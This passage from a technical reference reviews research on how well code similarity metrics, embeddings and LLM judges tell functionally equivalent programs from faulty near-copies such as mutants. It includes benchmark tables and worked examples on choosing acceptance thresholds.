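| LLaMA-3-8B | 48.8% | 0.890 | 0.800 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 0.904 | 0.838 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 65.2% | 0.904 | 0.830 |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 0.914 | 0.857 |

CodeLLaMA solved 1.8% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 66.5%, but their BERTScores differ by only 0.079. A reader who saw only CodeLLaMA's BERTScore of 0.835 might reasonably think the model was doing well. Its pass rate is suspiciously low for a model of this size and may come from a fault in how the code was prompted or extracted. Even so, almost all of its outputs failed, and they still had a high BERTScore.

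StarChat2 solved about fifteen times as many problems as WizardCoder but scored far lower on both metrics. Its average similarity of 0.570 is so low that it probably mixes ordinary scores with zeros, perhaps for empty answers, where a zero would be fair. WizardCoder's 0.858 is odd because its answers nearly always failed the tests.

Embedding similarity scores fall in a narrow range because many embedding models give high scores even to unrelated inputs. Zhou and colleagues scored random pairs of unrelated programs and found averages of 0.78 in Java and 0.76 in C++. They suggest rescaling the scores so that the average for unrelated programs becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. A Java score of 0.89 then becomes 0.5. They call the change cosmetic because it doesn't affect the ranking, but it helps readers who might otherwise think 0.89 is a high score.

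### Correct programs among their mutants

In *ExecRetrieval* (2026), Kapoor and Khan tested how well embeddings separate correct code from nearly identical faulty code. Their benchmark has 939 Python tasks, each with a written description, one correct program and up to four mutants, which are nearly identical but faulty versions of that program. The correct programs pass all their tests, usually seven to ten per task, and every mutant fails at least one. GPT-5.4 wrote the programs, tests and mutants. Kapoor and Khan had to run the mutants to confirm that they were faulty, because in earlier attempts with Claude Sonnet models, 127 of 400 supposedly faulty programs turned out to work.

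Kapoor and Khan put all 4,694 programs in one pool and had 23 embedding configurations rank them by similarity to each description. They also tried BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. This table shows how often the correct program appeared near the top:

| System | In first place | In the top 3 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 33.1% | 82.3% | 100% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 32.9% | 88.9% | 100% |
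| Mistral Embed | 22.4% | 79.5% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 21.4% | 78.4% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 11.3% | 70.1% | 98.5% |
| BM25 | 5.8% | 23.4% | 42.2% |
| The right five programs in random order | 20% | 60% | 100% |

The last row gives the chance level. If a system always found the correct program and its four mutants but ranked those five at random, the correct program would come first 20% of the time and score below at least one mutant the other 80%. In the benchmark, the correct program scored below at least one mutant in 66.8% of tasks with Gemini Embedding 2, which is better than chance, and in 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is only slightly better.

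Eighteen of the 23 configurations fell below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. This is probably because each mutant is the correct program with one edit, which can move the vector slightly towards the description or slightly away from it. If both directions were equally likely and the edits were independent, the correct program would come first only when all four edits moved the vector away, a chance of (1/2)⁴, or 6%. It would be in the top three 69% of the time. The figures for text-embedding-3-large, 11.3% and 70.1%, are close to this pattern.

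Kapoor and Khan then removed some of each task's mutants from the pool and recalculated how often the correct program came first:

| Mutants left in the pool | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 99.3% | 67.8% | 50.7% | 40.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 98.4% | 71.8% | 54.1% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| Mistral Embed | 92.8% | 61.5% | 42.5% | 30.4% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.6% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 29.0% | 21.4% |
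| Random choice among the task's programs | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

Gemini Embedding 2 almost always picks the correct program from a pool of about 4,690 when the pool contains none of the task's own mutants. Adding a single mutant reduces this to 68%, compared with 50% for a random choice between the mutant and the correct program. The model finds programs for the right task but only weakly separates those that work from those that don't. In 624 of the 628 cases where it ranked a wrong program first, that program was one of the task's own mutants.

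On average, the correct program's cosine similarity with the description was 0.002 below that of its highest-scoring mutant. A gap this small is no use for setting a threshold, particularly when the mutant has the higher score.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was not significantly better than the 4-billion-parameter version.

### Results by type of mutation

For each mutant and each embedding configuration, Kapoor and Khan checked whether the mutant scored at least as high as the correct program. Overall it did so 44.3% of the time:

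| Change to the correct program | Mutants | Scored at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Check for an edge case removed | 329 | 39.3% |
| Wrong operator, swapped arguments, or one of two off-by-one errors | 2,799 | 42.8% to 47.0%, depending on the type |
| Wrong comparison | 617 | 48.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so embeddings do little better than chance on any of these changes. They do worst on wrong comparisons, such as the one that made our two-number function return the smaller number. Removing an edge-case check is slightly easier to detect, perhaps because it usually deletes a whole line.

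Larger edits were not reliably easier to detect. Mutants that differed by one character scored at least as high as the correct program 43.4% of the time, and those that differed by 6 to 20 characters did so 47.5% of the time. Kapoor and Khan also tested four smaller open models on 371 tasks, combining up to four faults in one function. Such a function is still about the same topic as its description. The rate was 49.0% with one fault and 47.6% with four, a difference that could easily be chance.

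Some of the mutants are wrong only by a strict reading of the tests. One task asks for the smallest power of two that is at least "a given positive integer", but one of its tests supplies 0. One mutant differs from the original only in lacking the check for numbers below 2, which, judging from the published excerpt, seems to matter only for 0 and negative numbers. An embedding model can hardly infer the correct output for those inputs from the description. Kapoor and Khan acknowledge that tests may go beyond the stated domain, though a missing comparison or a swapped argument will usually affect results within it.

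ExecRetrieval compares descriptions with code, never code with code, so its percentages don't measure how often a candidate and a reference program with a high cosine are equivalent. A candidate that copies the reference would score 1, so that case is easy. Correct rewrites are harder to identify because they must be distinguished from mutants that copy nearly all of the reference. The CodeBERT scores from Nikiema and colleagues suggest the same weakness here, since mutants scored higher on average than equivalent programs.

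How large the problem is in practice depends on how often a collection holds both a correct program and a faulty near-copy of it. Kapoor and Khan didn't measure this, but they suggest some likely places, such as an index of old versions of a file or a coding agent's store of failed attempts.

### Bugs that people wrote

*CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on code written by people. For 348 contest problems in ten programming languages, it paired submissions accepted by the contest site with submissions that had failed, and measured how often each of 23 search systems scored the accepted program higher, where guessing would give 50%.

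The best system, Voyage-code-3, reached 59.6%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 52.2%, and nineteen systems scored below 50%. These programs differ in far more than one symbol, so the weakness seen in ExecRetrieval doesn't come only from its artificial mutants.

Results were better on 467 real Java bugs and their fixes, where Voyage-code-3 scored 68.2%. But a language model had written each description by summarising the fixed version, which may have biased the comparison towards that version. BM25, which only matches keywords, scored 64.9% on the same pairs.

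Some of these systems accept instructions along with the search text. Geng and colleagues instructed them to find higher-quality code, then lower-quality code, and the results hardly changed.

### Training on pairs that look alike

Embedding models can do well in ordinary training just by recognising the topic. The obvious remedy is to add non-matching examples on the same topic. If a correct program counts as a match and a faulty near-copy doesn't, recognising the topic is no longer enough to lower the training loss.

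Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, built such examples by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite programs in four ways. Some rewrites kept the behaviour and some changed it, and in each group some looked like the original and some didn't. Tests checked the behaviour, and a CodeBLEU threshold decided what counted as looking alike. Li and colleagues then retrained an embedding model called bge-en-icl on the pairs. The table shows the share that it classified correctly on two sets of tasks:

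| Pair | POJ-104 before | POJ-104 after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look alike, behave the same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Look different, behave the same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Look different, behave differently | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Look alike, behave differently | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

(Li and colleagues label these figures F1, but they seem to be plain shares. The last one, 0.975 before rounding, is 117 of 120 pairs.)

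The gains are large, and the model still accepted the equivalent pairs, but part of the gain may only be a change in the scale of its similarity scores. Before retraining, the model accepted 83% of the POJ-104 pairs that neither looked nor behaved alike, which suggests that the threshold was far too low. A stricter threshold might have fixed some of that without training. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would better measure what the model learned.

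The look-alike pairs are also easier to detect than mutants. Li and colleagues told the language model to write code with a similar structure but "absolutely different core functionality", so a program that adds up a list might become one that finds its largest item. These results don't show that the retrained model would detect a smaller change, such as a reversed comparison. The POJ-104 pairs came from only 104 tasks, and more than 8,000 rewrites were split between training and testing, so many tasks probably appeared in both.

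Geng and colleagues retrained two search models on pairs of better and worse programs, using contest problems that were not in their benchmark. They report improvements of 20% to 30% in how often the models ranked the better program first, with little effect on how well the models found relevant code. This result is more encouraging because the problems were new and the failed submissions were real. The reported improvement covers speed, security and outdated functions as well as correctness.

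### Training on mutants

Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, studied the problem closest to judging equivalence. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, and people who use mutants to check their tests want to remove these equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues left the embedding models unchanged and trained a small classifier on the models' vectors to decide whether a mutant was equivalent.

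On Java, the best of these classifiers had an average F1 of 82%. The reported averages imply that it accepted 128 of the 249 equivalent mutants (51%) and none of the 1,401 others. The vectors evidently contain information that a trained classifier can use but cosine similarity doesn't isolate. Retraining the embedding model along with the classifier gave the best results of all.

The classifier's perfect record on 1,401 mutants may overstate how well it would do on new programs. The mutants came from only 19 Java programs, and Shu and colleagues divided them at random, so the classifier had almost certainly seen other mutants of the same programs in training. It could have learned which parts of a particular program are safe to change. Testing it on programs excluded from training would show how much its accuracy depends on this. Results were weaker on C, where two of the ten embedding models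 did no better than always answering "equivalent".

Other training methods are meant to change the vectors themselves. *Cluster Purge Loss* (2025) notes that all the mutants of one program tend to cluster tightly. Its training loss pulls equivalent mutants towards the original and pushes the others outwards, just far enough to separate the two groups. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) describes related training for CodeBERT, using functions with a security flaw and their patched versions, which share most of their text.

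Such training may make a model worse at grouping programs by what they do. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, studied 14 code embedding models and found that those which preserved more detail about style and structure were worse at this. An equivalence test needs an unusual mix of sensitivity to detail and grouping by function, because the vector should ignore variable names and layout but change clearly when `>` becomes `<`.

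A model that learns to recognise mutants may also miss other mistakes. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) looked for a direction in a language model's internal vectors that separates correct programs from wrong ones. A direction fitted on correct programs and their mutants separated those pairs well. But when judging independent attempts at a task, it scored 5 points lower on HumanEval and 17 points lower on the harder BigCodeBench than a direction fitted on real failed attempts. A model's wrong programs often use a different algorithm or structure from the reference, so training on mutants alone leaves out much of what an evaluator needs to detect.

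## How the choice of test pairs changes a metric's apparent accuracy

Two studies of sentence embeddings found similar scores for paraphrases but came to opposite conclusions. In *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026), short continuations of spoken sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.861 with their paraphrases and 0.654 with unrelated text. The study took this as support for using embeddings to measure meaning. In *COSTRA 1.0* (2019), a dataset of rewritten sentences, paraphrases averaged 0.827, but sentences with the opposite meaning averaged 0.902. Sentences with a minimal edit that substantially changed the meaning averaged 0.945, and the study called the embeddings superficial.

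The two studies used different texts, but the main difference is what they compared the paraphrases with. A model that scored paraphrases above unrelated text but below negated sentences would support both conclusions.

AUC shows how much the mix of pairs matters. For a test set with two kinds of non-equivalent pairs, it is a weighted average:

AUC = *w* × AUC_unrelated + (1 − *w*) × AUC_near-copy

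Here *w* is the share of non-equivalent pairs that are unrelated, and the rest are near-copies such as mutants. Suppose a metric has an AUC of 0.99 against unrelated programs and 0.30 against mutants. If 90% of the non-equivalent pairs are unrelated, its overall AUC is 0.92. If only 10% are unrelated, the AUC is 0.37, worse than guessing.

### LoCaL and the metrics it tests

Dristi and Dwyer built a benchmark called LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie") from pairs of programs that look alike but behave differently, or look different but behave alike. They wanted to test metrics that researchers still use, such as CodeBLEU, which they had found in the evaluations of 93 publications. They also tested CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore.

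CodeScore differs from the others because Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained it on test results. They ran model-written programs on more than 100 tests per task, then trained a language model to predict, without running a program, whether it runs and what share of the tests it passes. Their motivating example is a bubble sort with `=` typed in place of `>`. It doesn't compile, but its BLEU score against the original is 0.961. A correct version with new variable names and an early exit scores 0.204.

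LoCaL's reference programs come from HumanEval, MBPP and two other collections: APPS, a set of programming problems, and PIE, which pairs slow programs with faster versions. Dristi and Dwyer asked GPT-4 to optimise the programs, for example by changing the algorithm or storing results for reuse, and took PIE's faster versions as they were. A tool called MutPy made the mutants. The benchmark has 3,117 pairs of Python programs:

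| Variant | Pairs | Average surface similarity | Average share of inputs with matching outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised rewrite | 465 | 0.644 | 98.5% |
| Mutant | 2,652 | 0.922 | 9.3% |

The last column comes from fuzzing. Dristi and Dwyer ran each pair of functions on 2,000 generated inputs and each pair of whole programs on 1,000, and averaged the share of matching outputs over five such runs. GPT-4 wrote rules to keep the inputs valid, and the researchers checked these rules by hand.

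The palindrome example from the start of this reference gives some reason for caution about these labels. Dristi and Dwyer give the mutant a functional similarity of 0.00, but both versions return False for "abc" and every other odd-length string that isn't a palindrome, because the middle letter always equals itself and makes the mutant return False. A varied set of strings should therefore give a figure well above zero. The two functions still aren't equivalent, since they disagree on "ab", so such an error would affect the exact labels more than the verdicts.

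### Scores for equivalent programs

Dristi and Dwyer first took 1,000 slow programs from PIE with their faster equivalents. Behaviour was the same within every pair, so a metric of behaviour should have given all of them about the same score. Instead, the scores rose with surface similarity:

| Metric | Rank correlation with surface similarity |
|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.88 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.87 |
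| CrystalBLEU | 0.59 |
| CodeScore | 0.35 |

CodeBLEU's figure is partly a result of how the measures are defined, because both CodeBLEU and Dristi and Dwyer's measure of surface similarity compare syntax trees. CrystalBLEU's correlation might have been higher if the metric hadn't returned zero for many pairs, which it did when it excluded nearly everything the two programs had in common.

A metric could have a high correlation here and still classify every pair correctly. If equivalent pairs scored from 0.8 to 1 depending on their appearance, and all other pairs scored below 0.7, a threshold of 0.75 would separate the two groups perfectly. These correlations show what changes the scores when behaviour is constant, but only a test set with both kinds of pairs can show that the metrics confuse equivalent and non-equivalent programs.

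### Replacing unrelated programs with mutants

The main evidence for CrystalBLEU was its distinguishability, the ratio of the average score of equivalent pairs to that of non-equivalent pairs. Dristi and Dwyer calculated this ratio for 100 equivalent pairs from PIE and 100 non-equivalent ones, which they made by pairing solutions to different problems. They then kept the equivalent pairs and replaced the others with mutants. These are averages over ten repetitions with new samples:

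| Metric | Equivalent pairs | Unrelated programs | Mutants | Ratio with unrelated programs | Ratio with mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |

All four metrics scored equivalent programs above unrelated ones and below mutants. CrystalBLEU had the highest ratio with unrelated programs and the lowest with mutants. It ignores common n-grams, so unrelated programs have almost no overlap left, but a mutant still shares nearly all of its remaining n-grams with the original.

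Dristi and Dwyer used only mutants whose output differed from the original program's on every input tested, so running both programs on any one of those inputs would have exposed the difference. The pairs still scored at least 0.97 on the metrics.

### Why the ratio is a weak measure

CodeBERTScore's ratio fell by only 28%, compared with 95% for CrystalBLEU's, because it could hardly have fallen further. Even unrelated programs get 0.71 from CodeBERTScore, and no score can exceed 1, so its ratio with those programs could be at most 1.41. Equivalent pairs scored 0.89, so replacing the unrelated programs couldn't bring the ratio below 0.89. It fell to 0.90, so the smaller percentage drop doesn't show that CodeBERTScore is the more robust metric.

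The ratio also depends on the scale, as Zhou and colleagues showed by raising scores to a power. Suppose every equivalent pair scores 0.89 and every unrelated pair scores 0.71. Raising these scores to the tenth power gives 0.312 and 0.033, which increases the ratio from 1.25 to 9.6.

Subtracting a floor has a similar effect. Subtracting 0.70 from the two scores leaves 0.19 and 0.01, a ratio of 19. The ratio of 9.56 that Zhou and colleagues reported for Java almost certainly comes from scores rescaled this way. Unrelated Java programs averaged 0.78, so unscaled scores, which have a maximum of 1, couldn't give a ratio above about 1.28. We therefore can't compare the 9.56 with the 1.25 that Dristi and Dwyer found for Python.

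The more useful result is that all four ratios fell below 1, because it means the average mutant outscored the average equivalent program. AUC would have measured how often an individual mutant outscored an individual equivalent program, and rescaling the scores wouldn't have changed the AUC.

### Average error and the mix of pairs

Dristi and Dwyer also measured the average absolute difference between a metric's score and the share of matching outputs. Their baseline was 854 pairs from CodeScore's own test data, mostly faulty answers by older language models, which they labelled again by fuzzing. Over the four metrics, the average error was 0.47 higher on LoCaL than on the baseline. The last column below is the error for a test set with as many rewrites as mutants, calculated from the two columns before it:

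| Metric | Baseline | All of LoCaL | Rewrites only | Mutants only | Half rewrites, half mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| CodeScore | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Mutants make up 85% of LoCaL, so they largely determine the overall error. CrystalBLEU has the lowest error of the four metrics on all of LoCaL, but the highest when rewrites and mutants are equal in number. With that equal mix, CodeBERTScore's error is slightly lower than on the baseline. CodeBERTScore's average score for LoCaL pairs was 0.91 regardless of how the programs behaved, which happens to be nearly right for rewrites but is badly wrong for mutants.

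A useless metric that scored every pair 0 would have an error of only 0.23 on LoCaL, because most of the pairs are mutants with labels near 0. These errors depend heavily on each metric's scale and on the mix of pairs, so they don't measure how often a metric's verdicts would be wrong.

CodeScore's developers trained it on model answers labelled by tests, and the baseline came from the part of that data they had held out for testing. Its error of 0.08 on the baseline shows that it learned to predict test results for such answers, but its error of 0.75 on LoCaL shows that this didn't carry over to near-copies that behave differently.

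### A second benchmark with both kinds of pairs

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, built a benchmark whose test set has 1,860 equivalent pairs of programs, made by changes such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Of the 2,555 non-equivalent pairs, 1,705 are unrelated programs and 850 are near-copies that differ by one reversed operator or value, such as `+` for `-` or True for False. The labels come from the type of change, not from running each pair.

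Maveli and colleagues reported average precision. They ranked all pairs by score and, for each equivalent pair, found the share of equivalent pairs among those ranked at or above it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. Random ranking would give about 42%, the share of equivalent pairs in the test set.

| Metric | Average precision |
|---|---|
| chrF | 55.3% |
| BERTScore | 54.9% |
| CodeBLEU | 50.7% |
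| BLEU | 48.5% |
| CrystalBLEU | 48.4% |
| CodeBERTScore | 47.5% |
| CodeScore | 46.5% |

These results look little better than guessing, even though two-thirds of the non-equivalent pairs should be easy to reject. A calculation suggests that the near-copies are responsible. If a metric ranked all 850 near-copies first, then the 1,860 equivalent pairs, then the unrelated programs, the share of pairs that are equivalent, counting down to the *k*th equivalent pair, would be *k*/(850 + *k*). Averaged over all 1,860 equivalent pairs, that share is 47%, close to what most of the code metrics achieved.

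This imaginary metric ranks every equivalent program above all the unrelated programs but below all the near-copies. Its AUC is 1 against the unrelated programs, 0 against the near-copies and 0.67 overall, so an evaluator who reported only one of these figures could call it perfect, hopeless or mediocre. Other rankings could produce an average precision of 47%, but this one fits the pattern that Dristi and Dwyer found.

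### When a high score for a near-copy is correct

CrystalBLEU does well when the task is to find copied code. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* compared copied Java programs with independently written ones. CrystalBLEU was the best single metric, with an AUC of 0.850 on the combined data, compared with 0.777 for JPlag, a dedicated plagiarism detector. On one dataset, its AUC reached 0.942 after comments and import lines were removed.

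That dataset consists of accepted solutions to 21 programming contest problems. Both programs in each pair seem to solve the same problem. If so, nearly all the pairs, copied or independent, are functionally equivalent, at least on the contest's tests. A perfect test of equivalence would give both groups the same score and have an AUC of about 0.5. CrystalBLEU's AUC of 0.942 is good evidence that it detects shared wording, which is consistent with its failure on mutants.

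The result also depends on how much the copier changed. CrystalBLEU's AUC was 0.994 for copies with new comments or layout but 0.745 for copies with different loops and conditions, although neither change should affect behaviour. CodeBERTScore scored nearly all pairs above 0.99, copied or not, so its scores did not separate copies from other pairs well.

### Whether such pairs are contrived

One could reasonably object that Dristi and Dwyer chose pairs to make the metrics fail. They reply that optimisation and mutation are established practices in software engineering. This is a good defence of the optimised rewrites, since people ask models to make programs faster. It is a weaker defence of the mutants, because programmers usually create mutants to check their tests, and a model's mistakes may look different from mutants.

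The baseline gives the objection some support. Dristi and Dwyer counted the pairs that had a surface similarity of at least 0.90 but produced matching outputs on at most 10% of inputs. They found 249 in a balanced sample of 854 LoCaL pairs and none among the 854 baseline pairs. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) also found that wrong programs can look very different from the original. The study used GPT-3.5 to write programs from altered task descriptions. These programs had an average BLEU distance of about 0.7 from the original, compared with 0.031 for mutants with small edits.

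But the 10% limit leaves out near-copies that fail only occasionally. Zhou and colleagues show a real example in an answer to a HumanEval task in Java, which asks how many times one string occurs in another, including overlaps. After each match, the wrong answer moves forward by the length of the shorter string, where it should move by one character. It counts "aa" twice in "aaaa" when the correct number is three, but it agrees with a correct program whenever no occurrences overlap. (CodeBERTScore preferred a correct answer in this case, and METEOR preferred the wrong one.)

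Near-copies are also more likely when a model starts from existing code. In bug repair, the faulty function is often a near-copy of its fix. In refactoring, the model edits the reference and can easily alter a condition. In translation between programming languages, the model often follows the original line by line, as TransCoder did when it kept `/` where Python needed `//`. Maveli and colleagues also cite typing and copy-and-paste errors by human programmers as a source of near-copies.

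The objection therefore applies in part to programs that a model writes from a description, and much less to edits of existing programs. Neither LoCaL's mix of pairs nor a mix of unrelated programs is likely to match a particular project. Someone checking refactorings would learn more from a sample of their own model's rewrites, labelled by running them.

### Retraining CodeScore on LoCaL

Dristi and Dwyer also tried to reduce the problem by training CodeScore on pairs like those in LoCaL. They kept the training set at 2,026 pairs and replaced a growing share of the original data with LoCaL pairs. For testing, they used 259 ordinary pairs and 259 LoCaL pairs based on PIE programs, which they had left out of training. Each figure is the average error of five models:

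| Share of LoCaL pairs in training | Error on ordinary pairs | Error on held-out LoCaL pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The error on LoCaL pairs fell by about 85%, and even a small share of such pairs in training halved it. This is encouraging, but the starting model was poor. Its error on ordinary pairs was 0.44, while the published CodeScore, trained on far more data, had an error of 0.08. A model that always answered 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, so an error that stayed between 0.40 and 0.48 doesn't show that the training preserved a useful ability. Nobody has shown whether the published model could learn from LoCaL without losing accuracy on ordinary pairs.

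The held-out pairs used new programs but were built the same way as the training pairs: near-copies were mostly wrong, and programs that looked different were mostly right. A model could do well on them by learning that the more two programs look alike, the less they behave alike. It would then give an exact copy a low score. The results on ordinary pairs suggest that the model didn't fully learn this rule, though it may have learned part of it. Most ordinary pairs neither look nor behave alike, so the rule would have given them high scores and probably an error well above 0.48.

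Other trained models also remain sensitive to how a program is written. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested detectors trained to recognise programs that do the same thing. Word-level rewrites that preserved behaviour lowered accuracy in all 29 evaluations, and rewriting constants lowered it by almost 25 points for a CodeBERT-based detector on one dataset. *Auto-SPT* (2025) reports that recent code embedding models aren't robust to behaviour-preserving rewrites either.

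A stricter test of the retrained CodeScore would include exact copies, harmless small edits such as `b < a` for `a > b`, and wrong programs that look nothing like the reference. A model that relied on resemblance to the reference as a sign of error would reject the copies and harmless edits and accept the wrong programs.

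## Turning a similarity score into a verdict

Someone checking a model's rewrites has to accept or reject each one. A threshold on a similarity score can do this only if equivalent pairs usually score above the others, and often they don't. Meeus and colleagues studied whether models had memorised functions from their training data, by giving a model the start of a function and comparing its continuation with the original. One original function loads passwords and addresses from a settings file. A model's version of it matched the original on every test input. Another function builds a web address for a translation service. A model's version of that one used the wrong range for a random number and returned a full address where the original returned only part of one, so it never matched. The scores were:

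| Score | Settings loader (equivalent) | Address builder (not equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Cosine, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LLM judge | 0.90 | 0.80 |

No threshold on any of the first three scores accepts the loader pair and rejects the address builder pair. The last row comes from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate whether two outputs are equivalent. A threshold of 0.85 on its ratings classifies both pairs correctly.

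### Seventeen metrics against test results

To measure how often this happens, Meeus and colleagues compared 17 metrics and judges with test results on 4,510 Python functions completed by OLMo-3-32B, an open model. They counted a completion as equivalent if it agreed with the original on at least 80% of inputs. By this standard, 89 completions, or 1.97%, were equivalent.

No metric had a correlation above 0.53 with the share of matching inputs. That is partly because 82% of the completions matched on no input at all, while the metrics gave many of them middling scores. Every metric had an AUC above 0.80, which sounds much better. The table shows what share of the equivalent pairs each one found when the threshold let through 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the others:

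| Metric | AUC | Found at 0.1% | Found at 1% | Found at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.82 | 17% | 26% | 57% |
| BLEU | 0.83 | 15% | 29% | 60% |
| CodeBLEU | 0.83 | 15% | 34% | 60% |
| Cosine, four embedding models | 0.81–0.82 | 4–11% | 27–30% | 55–61% |
| Best LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.94 | 49% | 68% | 83% |

Embeddings did no better than BLEU here. With only 89 equivalent pairs, the 95% confidence interval at the 1% setting is 20% to 40% for BLEU and 21% to 41% for the best embedding model, so we can't rank them. The judge's interval, 58% to 78%, is clearly higher. Its 68% may be a slight overestimate, because it is the best result from six combinations of model and prompt.

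Meeus and colleagues used a fixed BLEU threshold of 0.75 in their memorisation audit of the same model. It missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that BLEU flagged were not equivalent, again by the 80% standard. One near-verbatim copy was of a function that simulates spreading dust. The original adds a new value to each cell of a grid, but the copy overwrites the cell. The two functions gave the same output on 70% of inputs.

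The 0.75 threshold comes from research on near-verbatim copying, so it wasn't designed to identify equivalent programs. A lower threshold would identify more of them, but one low enough to accept the settings loader would also accept the faulty address builder.

### How often an accepted pair is equivalent

An evaluator who has just accepted a pair wants to know the chance that it really is equivalent. This depends on the true positive rate *T*, the false positive rate *F* and the base rate π:

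share of accepted pairs that are equivalent = π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

In the OLMo data there are 89 equivalent pairs and 4,421 others. A false positive rate of 1% means accepting 44 of the others, whichever metric is used. The last column applies the same error rates to a collection in which half the pairs are equivalent:

| Metric | Equivalent pairs accepted | Others accepted | Acceptances that are right | If half the pairs were equivalent |
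|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best LLM judge | 61 | 44 | 58% | 99% |
| Best embedding model | 27 | 44 | 38% | 97% |
| BLEU | 26 | 44 | 37% | 97% |

With so few equivalent pairs, almost two-thirds of BLEU's acceptances are wrong, even though its false positive rate is only 1%. When half the pairs are equivalent, BLEU's acceptances are nearly as reliable as the judge's, but it still misses 71% of the equivalent pairs.

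A weaker judge's acceptances can be more reliable when a larger share of the pairs are equivalent. On functions in C, the best judge that Meeus and colleagues tested found only 30% of the equivalent pairs at the 1% setting. But 8.1% of all the C pairs were equivalent, so about 72% of its acceptances would be correct, compared with 58% for the stronger judge on Python.

If most pairs are equivalent, a judge's rejections become unreliable. Most of the refactorings that Dristi and Dwyer tested showed no difference from the original. Suppose 750 of 1,000 rewrites are equivalent, and a judge accepts 68% of the equivalent rewrites and 1% of the faulty ones, the rates above. It rejects about 238 equivalent rewrites and 248 faulty ones, so roughly half its rejections are mistakes. The real result would probably be worse, because faulty rewrites are often near-copies of the original and harder to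 reject than the completions in the OLMo data.

### Choosing and checking a threshold

The safest way to set a threshold is to label a random sample of pairs from the outputs to be judged, either by running both programs in each pair or by having people compare the texts. An evaluator can then split the labelled pairs into two groups, using one to choose the threshold and the other to measure its error rates. Using the same group for both makes the threshold look better than it is, because it was chosen to fit those particular pairs.

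Reusing a threshold or error rate from another dataset is risky, even when the programming language and models are the same. On two collections of Python functions completed by OLMo-3-32B, a judge based on LLaMA 3.3 70B and using the same prompt found 60% of equivalent pairs in one and 33% in the other, at a false positive rate of 1% in both. An embedding threshold also needs to be reset whenever the embedding model changes.

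Confirming a low false positive rate takes many labelled pairs. If a rule wrongly accepts none of 300 non-equivalent pairs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rule's false positive rate is below 1%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. When equivalent pairs are rare, it makes sense to collect extra ones to measure the true positive rate, but the formula above should still use the base rate from the original random sample.

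The choice also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose wrongly accepting a pair costs *A* and wrongly rejecting one costs *R*. If a pair has a probability *p* of being equivalent, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average and rejecting it costs *pR*. Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, an evaluator should accept only pairs with at least a 91% chance of being equivalent. To estimate this chance, the evaluator can group the labelled pairs by score and calculate the share of equivalent pairs in each group.

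The best judge's three settings give an idea of how much this matters. Take 1,000 equivalent and 1,000 non-equivalent pairs, and let a wrong rejection cost 1:

| False positive rate | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Total cost if *A* = 1 | If *A* = 10 | If *A* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 510 | 511 | 520 | 610 |
| 1% | 10 | 317 | 327 | 417 | 1,317 |
| 10% | 100 | 174 | 274 | 1,174 | 10,174 |

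Each cost ratio has a different best setting. A wrong rejection might take up a few minutes of a programmer's time, while a wrong acceptance could put a faulty payment function into use, so ratios of 100 or more are plausible. The best setting also depends on the base rate. If only 40 of the 2,000 pairs were equivalent, the strictest setting would have the lowest total cost even if both errors were weighted equally (about 22, against 32 and 203 for the other settings).

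### What the judge is asked

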